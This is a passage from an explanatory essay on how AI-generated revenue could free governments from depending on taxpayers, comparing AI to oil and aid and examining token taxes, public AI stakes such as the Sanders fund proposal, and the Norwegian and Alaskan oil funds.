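Foreign ownership of AI makes the problem worse. In a simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a foreign company runs a country's AI systems, charges local firms a tax-deductible license fee, and books its profit elsewhere, so the country's corporate tax raises almost nothing. Such a country could lose its wage taxes without gaining AI revenue. It would then be poor, which rentier states usually are not. If richer countries supported it with transfers, it would become dependent on aid in Deaton's sense.

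When the state does capture the income, it no longer needs its citizens' cooperation or gets a return on educating them. Drago and Laine observe that citizens of oil states could do work worth taxing, but their rulers have no reason to develop it. Under full automation, there would be no such work. The loss may begin before then, since Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think machines will soon have. States also have reasons besides tax to build schools. A study by Agustina Paglayan traces public school systems to rulers' fear of unrest and their wish to teach obedience. An AI-funded government might keep its schools open for the same reasons.

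### The worked example with AI revenue

In the worked example above, a government grants its citizens a say if its loss from ruling without consent, v × c × T, is greater than k. As before, c is 0.25 and k is 10. Aid of 100 left the tax base T at 80. Now suppose that AI cuts T to 20 but brings in 160 from AI companies. If citizens cooperate, the state has 180 in both cases, so an extra unit of revenue is worth the same to it and v is 0.4.

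| | Aid | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from citizens (T) | 80 | 20 |
| Other revenue | 100 | 160 |
| Total | 180 | 180 |
| v × c × T with plenty of money (v = 0.4) | 8 | 2 |
| v × c × T when money is short (v = 1) | 20 | 5 |

When money is plentiful, both governments can ignore their citizens, because the losses from doing so, 8 and 2, are each less than 10. If the aid then stops, or AI revenue falls from 160 to 60, each state is left with 80 and v returns to 1. The government that lived on aid would now lose 20 by refusing its citizens a say, so it has to grant one. The government funded by AI would lose only 5, so it can still refuse. Losing outside money therefore makes a government bargain with its citizens again only if they still provide enough tax revenue. With these numbers, T would have to be above 40, or the state so poor that v rose above 2, before the AI-funded government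 had to give its citizens a say.

If AI revenue fell because the companies moved their profits abroad while their systems kept doing the work, T would stay at 20. If it fell because the systems stopped working, people would presumably get their jobs back, and T and the citizens' leverage would recover together.

The same inequality applies to the companies. If they too could withhold a quarter of what they pay, ruling without their consent would cost the government 0.4 × 0.25 × 160 = 16, which is more than 10. The government would therefore give the companies a say, if doing so cost no more than giving citizens one, and the fiscal contract would continue, but between the state and a few companies.

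### Aid, oil and AI compared

| | Aid | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the flow | Donor governments and agencies | Mostly the state, since the nationalizations of the 1970s | Mostly private companies in a few countries |
| Can it run out? | Yes, when donors choose | Yes, as fields empty or demand falls | Not by depletion, but a state can lose its share |
| Does it displace labor? | Hardly | Little, though it employs few people | Potentially most of it |
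| Does it replace soldiers and officials? | No, it pays them | No, it pays them | Possibly |
| Does the source have bargaining power? | Yes, but donors seldom use it | Little, once the state owns the oil | Probably a great deal |

A ruler whose revenue could run out has some reason to maintain other sources, though rulers often ignore that reason. Nineteenth-century Peru earned so much from exporting guano as fertilizer that it abolished other taxes. A British observer complained that a wise government would have treated the income as temporary. The Intelligence Curse describes a more recent case, Saudi Arabia, where the search for income beyond oil has coincided with some reform in the treatment of women. Drago and Laine expect no such pressure to find other income under AI, because AI does not run out. That is true of the technology, but a country's revenue from it could vanish if a rival's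 companies built better systems.

AI's effect on soldiers and officials may matter more than its effect on taxes. Mobutu needed aid because he had to pay people to keep him in power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such people also restrain a government, because it risks a coup if it treats the groups it recruits from too badly, and because individual soldiers and police can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints and make revolt less likely to succeed. Drago and Laine use the same point against the example of Oman, arguing that a government that could detect and defeat any uprising would not need to buy off its people as the Sultan did.

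Some historical evidence links weapons to political power. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare, in which scarce bronze favored a small warrior elite and cheaper iron later made mass armies possible. Power became less concentrated, and economic inequality fell.

The worked example leaves out this restraint. To include it, let R be the harm the government would suffer from strikes, mutinies or revolt if it refused citizens a say. The government then grants the say if v × c × T + R > k. When money is plentiful, R has to exceed only 2 in the aid case, because the threat of lost taxes already contributes 8. In the AI case, R has to exceed 8. AI revenue would make citizens rely much more on other kinds of pressure, and automated police and soldiers would reduce that pressure too.

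AI companies would have more power over a government than aid donors do. Donors find it hard to carry out their threats, as in Ghana, but a company can move its profits or investment for ordinary commercial reasons. If the tax office and the police also ran on its systems, the government would depend on it for more than money. Governments could take the companies over, as they did with oil in the 1970s, but this would be harder for a country whose AI suppliers are abroad.

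### AI may yield little rent

An oil field keeps much of its value whatever its owner does, but an AI company has to keep investing or its rivals will overtake it. Competition may also push prices down until the remaining rent could hardly fund a government.

This is a serious objection to the oil comparison, and nobody knows how large the rents will be. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculated that AI would have to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation before its profits could fund a basic income worth 11 percent of GDP without new taxes. The calculation gives a condition for large public revenue but doesn't establish whether AI companies will keep the profits. Drago and Laine expect owners of land, energy, chips and data centers to do well too, so competition among AI developers might just move the rent to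 their suppliers.

Even if rent were scarce, citizens would not necessarily regain their leverage. In the worked example, T falls because machines do the work, whether or not anyone makes a large profit from them. A state with little AI revenue would be weaker and poorer, but unless it became very poor, it would still gain little from the cooperation of people with nothing to tax. The objection therefore weakens the claim that a rich government would neglect its people much more than the claim that they would lose their leverage over it.

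### People would still own and buy things

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that taxes on consumption, rather than wages, could become the main source of revenue once AI displaces labor. They expect this to work only for a time, because AI systems may eventually use a growing share of resources, leaving human consumption too small a tax base.

If people live on payments from the state, a tax on their spending returns some of the state's own money. A government that pays someone 100 and takes back 20 in sales tax could have just paid 80, so the tax gives that person no leverage. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar reversal, in which a government that distributes the wealth AI produces has economic power over its citizens rather than the other way around. Consumption taxes support the fiscal contract only to the extent that people have income from outside the state.

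Capital can provide such income. If most households owned enough of it, T might not fall below 40, and the worked example would favor them. If a small group owned nearly all of it, the government would need only that group's cooperation, like the autocrat who consults a few merchants. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's warning that owning capital may not preserve power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

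### Votes without taxes

Citizens of a democracy can vote whether or not they pay tax, so they would keep the vote if their wages disappeared. They could use it to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. Drago and Laine largely accept this for as long as democracy works, and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. But they worry that a state that spends heavily on its people might fall behind one that spends the money on AI.

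Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect elections to continue but to decide less, as politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and advise on them, and as legislation becomes harder for people to follow. They also expect governments to have less to lose by taking rights away from people who contribute little. They offer no direct evidence for these predictions beyond the rentier comparison.

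The history of the franchise gives some reason for concern. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that concedes exactly as much as it must to prevent a revolution. A promise made under threat is not credible once the threat has passed, so people demand something more lasting, such as the vote. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the franchise when the threat of revolution was high, which fits this account. If that threat produced the vote, a government with automated security forces would no longer face the same pressure. However, a permanent concession is meant to outlast the threat, and in many countries the vote has done so for generations.

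A critic in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* thought the series gave too much weight to slow economic effects. The critic argued that if humanity loses control for reasons other than misaligned AI, coups, propaganda or lobbying that use AI are more likely causes than people's lack of economic power. The reply was that coups and lobbying become much easier once people no longer matter economically. Both could be right, but if coups are the main danger, who controls the army and AI systems is a more urgent question than where the state gets its revenue.

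### Whether democracies would behave like Norway

The statistical studies above suggest that oil does little harm to established democracies. Several countries that expect large AI revenue are old democracies, so they might keep their institutions.

Drago and Laine reply that few countries resemble Norway. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy, a working legal system and an attentive press. A commenter on their series objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. This objection is fair, but the statistical studies do not depend on those two countries.

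Norway has also never faced the situation that the AI argument describes. Most of its state revenue does not come from oil, and Norwegians still work, pay tax and staff the army and the ministries. Norway kept its democracy after it gained oil revenue, but it has not had to do so after losing most of the revenue it raised by taxing its people.

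## Taxes, public shareholdings and dividends as ways to fund the state from AI

A government could get a share of the income from AI by taxing AI companies or their customers, or by holding shares in the companies, and it could pay the money to citizens as dividends. These options differ in who depends on whom, which matters for accountability at least as much as the amount they raise. At present, none would raise much outside a few countries.

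### Where governments get their money now

Rich countries still fund their governments mainly through taxes on work and spending. The table gives each tax's percentage of total tax revenue in 2023, the latest year with final figures. The data come from *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) by the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries.

| | OECD average | United States | South Korea | Norway |
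|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 | 19.8 | 23.0 |
| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| Taxes on consumption | 31.3 | 16.6 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 8.6 | 14.4 | 28.8 |
| Property tax | 5.1 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 2.8 |
| Other | 2.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Personal income tax is largely a tax on wages. The OECD (2025) broke down the sources of this tax in 29 countries and found that employment was the largest in every country and provided 60 to 80 percent of the revenue in 15 of them. Together with social security contributions, this suggests that taxes on work provide roughly 40 to 45 percent of tax revenue in the average rich country, more than three times as much as taxes on company profits.

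The leading AI companies are small compared with these sums. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit the quarter before (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026) and an even larger operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026).

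At that pace, the two companies sell about $108 billion a year. American governments at all levels collect roughly $7.7 trillion a year in taxes, about a quarter of the country's $30 trillion or so economy. The two companies' entire sales therefore equal 1.4 percent of US tax revenue. But corporate tax falls on profits, and the companies have hardly any. If a fifth of their sales were taxable profit, the federal rate of 21 percent would raise about $4.5 billion, less than 0.1 percent of US tax revenue.

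These figures leave out most of the AI industry. Much of what the two companies spend goes to suppliers of chips and data centers, and some of those suppliers are already very profitable.

### South Korea's chip windfall

South Korea may come closest to having a government that relies on AI income. Its finance ministry expects national tax revenue of 478.6 trillion won (about $353 billion) in 2026, up from 373.9 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). Corporate tax is expected to provide 136.4 trillion of that, up 61 percent in one year. The main reason is AI data centers' demand for chips. The ministry estimates the combined operating profit of the two big chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, at 638 trillion won, seven times the 2025 figure. It expects corporate tax to overtake income tax in 2027, raising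 216.7 trillion won compared with 180 trillion from income tax, as Park reports in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (2026).

Most of this money had yet to arrive by the middle of 2026. The two chipmakers paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). That is about 4 percent of the 274 trillion won the government had collected in national taxes by the end of July. Companies pay much of the tax on a year's profits the following year, so the larger sums are still forecasts.

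Korea is also not yet the kind of state that the AI argument describes, because the boom has increased the taxes people pay (T in the worked example). The ministry expects income tax receipts to grow by 16.9 percent, partly because of bonuses at the chipmakers and a special dividend from Samsung. But the government's dependence on two companies in an industry known for booms and busts has grown faster. In 2024, corporate tax receipts fell by the equivalent of 1.1 percent of GDP, which accounted for most of a drop in Korea's total tax revenue.

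The government plans to put the windfall into a fund that would finance large AI and semiconductor projects and help young people find housing and jobs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*. Jun (2026), in *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*, puts the fund's potential resources at 212.3 trillion won. Spending chip taxes on the chip industry would tie the state still more closely to the two companies. But business and labor are publicly disputing how far the state should reach into corporate earnings, as Jung (2026) describes in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*. Korea also had a working democracy and a broad tax base before the windfall, as Norway did before oil.

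### Taxing AI companies and AI use

A tax on profits raises nothing from a company that makes a loss, and little from one that books its profits abroad. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which avoids both problems. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes, and AI companies already charge many customers by the token. The tax would be a surcharge on the sale, paid to the country where the customer uses the model. If sales held up, a 10 percent surcharge on everything Anthropic and OpenAI now sell would raise about $11 billion a year worldwide, even while both companies lose money.

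The state would depend on the companies to count the tokens honestly. Irwin and colleagues want auditors to check the counts from outside and later to inspect the companies' own systems. The tax would also miss firms that run freely downloadable models on their own machines, since nobody sells them any tokens. And it would raise the cost of a business input. Economists usually prefer to tax final consumption, because taxes on inputs push firms toward less efficient ways of producing.

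How much the tax does for accountability depends largely on who bears it. If millions of people see it on their bills, they have some reason to ask what the government does with the money, as with any sales tax. If a few highly automated firms use most of the tokens, the government again needs the cooperation of only those firms.

Korinek and Lockwood treat taxes on AI systems themselves as a later step, for when human consumption has become too small a tax base. They compare the problem to harvesting, because the more a government takes each year, the more slowly AI capital grows and the less there is to tax later. The right rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future. Taxing AI heavily now, when it provides so little revenue, could cost more in lost growth than it raises.

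A country without its own AI companies has the most to gain from taxing sales, since it cannot tax the companies' profits. But the government of the country where the companies are based may oppose the tax. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies, many of them American, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A state that funded itself by taxing foreign AI might need the consent of the American or Chinese government more than the consent of its own citizens. This would resemble dependence on aid, except that foreign governments are probably more willing to defend their companies than donors are to enforce conditions on aid.

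### Proposals for public stakes

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The threshold is $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan congressional list, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would hold the shares and could vote them to block harmful decisions.

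Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that an annual dividend of 5 percent would pay every American over $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is enough for those payments. But that is more than three times the combined annual sales of Anthropic and OpenAI, so at first almost all of the money would have to come from other companies' profits or from selling shares.

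On June 5, President Trump expressed interest in a related idea in which "pieces could be given to the American public", and said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on some economic issues (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund whose returns might go to households.

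By early July, Altman was floating the idea that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to the US government, Moon reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. OpenAI is now raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so its contribution would be worth about $62 billion. A 5 percent yearly return on that would pay each American about $9 a year.

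None of these proposals had taken effect by December 2026. Congress had not passed the Sanders bill, and neither the White House nor OpenAI seemed to have announced an agreement. But about seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

### The state as owner and regulator

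A state that owns part of an industry loses money when it regulates that industry strictly. Suppose the Sanders fund existed and a new safety rule would lower the value of the AI companies by 10 percent. If the dividend stayed at 5 percent of the fund, every American would lose about $100 a year. Officials would have to defend that loss to voters, who would not see the accident that the rule prevented. The same financial interest could make officials more lenient toward monopolies, since an AI company with few competitors pays its owners more.

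Taxes create the same conflict in a weaker form. At the federal rate, the government gets 21 cents of each dollar of profit. If it also owned half the shares, it would have a claim on about 60 cents.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the bill would give the government major control over the companies and a reason to ensure they never fail. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if they lose value, which is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But once millions of households relied on the dividend, a government would find it very hard to let a large AI company collapse.

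Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, see public ownership as a source of democratic control. Their main question is whether the public will have a meaningful say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They point, for example, to Volkswagen and Renault, where public shareholders have helped limit how many jobs move abroad. They criticize how the Trump administration has acquired its stakes in more than two dozen companies, starting with 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, because the public had little or no part in the decision.

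Their argument has force, because a shareholder with half the votes can stop a dangerous project that no regulation covers. But this power protects citizens only to the extent that they control whoever votes the shares. The members of Sanders's commission would owe their seats to the president and Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* says they would have "sweeping influence" over the sector.

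In the worked example, a government living on AI revenue had to listen only to the companies. If public ownership gave it control of them, it would not need to listen to them either. Andersen and Ross's finding about the oil nationalizations of the 1970s is consistent with this. Public ownership would reduce the risk that AI companies capture the state, but if citizens had already lost their influence over the government, it would remove one of the last outside interests that could restrain the government.

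### Dividends and the state's hold over citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that paying AI revenue to citizens may weaken the citizens' position, even though it would give them a share of the wealth. People who have lost their economic power to AI would turn to the state to tax AI companies and share the proceeds, and the state would then decide how much they live on. They would come to rely entirely on their political influence, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken at the same time.

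A government that can stop people's payments could benefit from that power without using it, because people who could lose their whole income might avoid protests or keep quiet online. The danger is greatest where officials can treat people differently, for example by attaching conditions or reviewing individual claims. Equal payments to everyone under a fixed rule would make it much harder to put pressure on individuals, though a government could still cut the payments for everyone.

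Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they show that people who depend on the state can still have political power where elections work. In rich countries, many pensioners no longer work and live mainly on state payments, yet politicians are usually afraid to offend them because they vote in large numbers. But unlike people whom AI had kept out of work all their lives, pensioners can say that they paid for their pensions while they worked, and that their children still work and pay tax.

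### Paying the money out and taxing it back

Some development economists have proposed a way for oil states to recreate the fiscal contract. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian suggested in 2003 that Nigeria distribute its oil revenue directly to its citizens. In *Oil to Cash* (2011), Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development added that the government should tax these payments as ordinary income. It would then have to build a tax system and ask people for money they had already received. Citizens would know how much the oil had earned and how much the government was taking. The experiments in Uganda and Congo give this idea some support, since people there became more demanding when someone took, or tried to take, their own money.

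The worked example shows when this could succeed with AI. The state there had 20 in tax from citizens and 160 from AI companies. If a law sends all 160 to citizens and the government taxes back 60, its tax from citizens rises from 20 to T = 80 and it has no other revenue. This is the same as the original case without aid, so the government again grants citizens a say.

Two things can undo this result. If the government deducts the 60 before it pays people, they cannot withhold any of it, so only the original 20 is at risk and refusing costs the government just 5. If the government can repeal the law and keep the 160, it returns to its original position.

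So the money would have to reach citizens without going through the government, perhaps through shares they own or a trust that the government cannot easily take money from. A ruler with a loyal army could still seize it. Many governments already tax the benefits they pay. Taxes on pensions and social transfers provide almost 30 percent of Italy's personal income tax revenue, according to the OECD, but Italian pensioners get their influence from their votes, not from this tax.

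Iran's experience shows how little payments achieve on their own. In December 2010, the government raised fuel prices and began paying most citizens about $45 a month each. Inflation soon eroded much of the payments' value, and the government became no more accountable. Iran did not tax the money back, so it did not test Moss's full proposal. No oil state seems to have done so, and rulers have less reason to adopt the proposal the more it would constrain them.

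### Norway's fund

Norway takes most of the profit from its oil and gas through a tax rate of 78 percent, direct shares in the fields and a two-thirds stake in the oil company Equinor. All of the state's net oil income goes into a fund, which was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian. The central bank manages the fund and invests it only abroad. Under a 2001 rule, governments may spend only the fund's expected real return over time, which they estimated at 4 percent a year until 2017 and 3 percent since. Three percent is about $60 billion a year, which covers between a fifth and a quarter of the government's budget.

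Money from Norway's oil fund goes into the annual budget rather than to citizens as checks, and parliament debates it along with everything else. The spending rule also protects the budget from sudden changes in oil income. In 2024, Norway's corporate tax revenue fell by 2.2 percent of GDP, which would have caused a crisis in many countries, but most of the drop only reduced what went into the fund. The rule is a political agreement that parliament could abandon. It has lasted because parties and voters support it, which suggests that accountability protects the fund. It is weaker evidence that a fund makes a government accountable.

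Norway also limits the conflict between owning and regulating. Its fund may not hold more than 10 percent of a company's voting shares, and other countries regulate the companies it invests in. At home, where the state owns much of the oil industry, it set up the regulator and the state oil company as separate bodies in 1972. A Norwegian-style AI fund would hold small stakes in companies around the world, and Norway's fund already has large holdings in Nvidia and Microsoft. Such a fund would give a country some AI revenue without making it the controlling owner of companies it must regulate, but it would not provide the influence that Wilkins and Tucker want.

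### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has put part of its oil income into its Permanent Fund since 1976, and the fund is now worth $91 billion. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and began paying a yearly dividend in 1982. Every eligible resident gets the same amount. By law, the total payout should be about half of the fund's average earnings over five years. Jay Hammond, the governor who started the dividend, hoped that recipients would guard the fund against politicians.

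For a long time, Alaska's voters protected the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent rejected using some of the Permanent Fund's earnings to pay for government. But in 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, cutting each person's payment from just over $2,000 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legal formula did not oblige the state to pay. Since 2018, the state has drawn around 5 percent of the fund's average value each year for both dividends and the budget, so larger dividends leave less for schools and roads. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

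This is some evidence for the fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*, since Alaska reduced a payment that everyone received equally, even though voters valued it and elections were free. Voters responded by electing Mike Dunleavy governor in 2018 after he promised larger dividends, but the legislature mostly declined to fund them. An Alaskan who lost $1,000 in dividends would usually still have a job, but someone living on an AI dividend would not.

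Alaska pays its residents a dividend and does not tax their personal income. Its politicians have repeatedly considered an income tax but have so far preferred to shrink the dividend. A dividend cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four as much as a $4,000 tax, but the government does not have to collect the money, so residents cannot refuse to pay.
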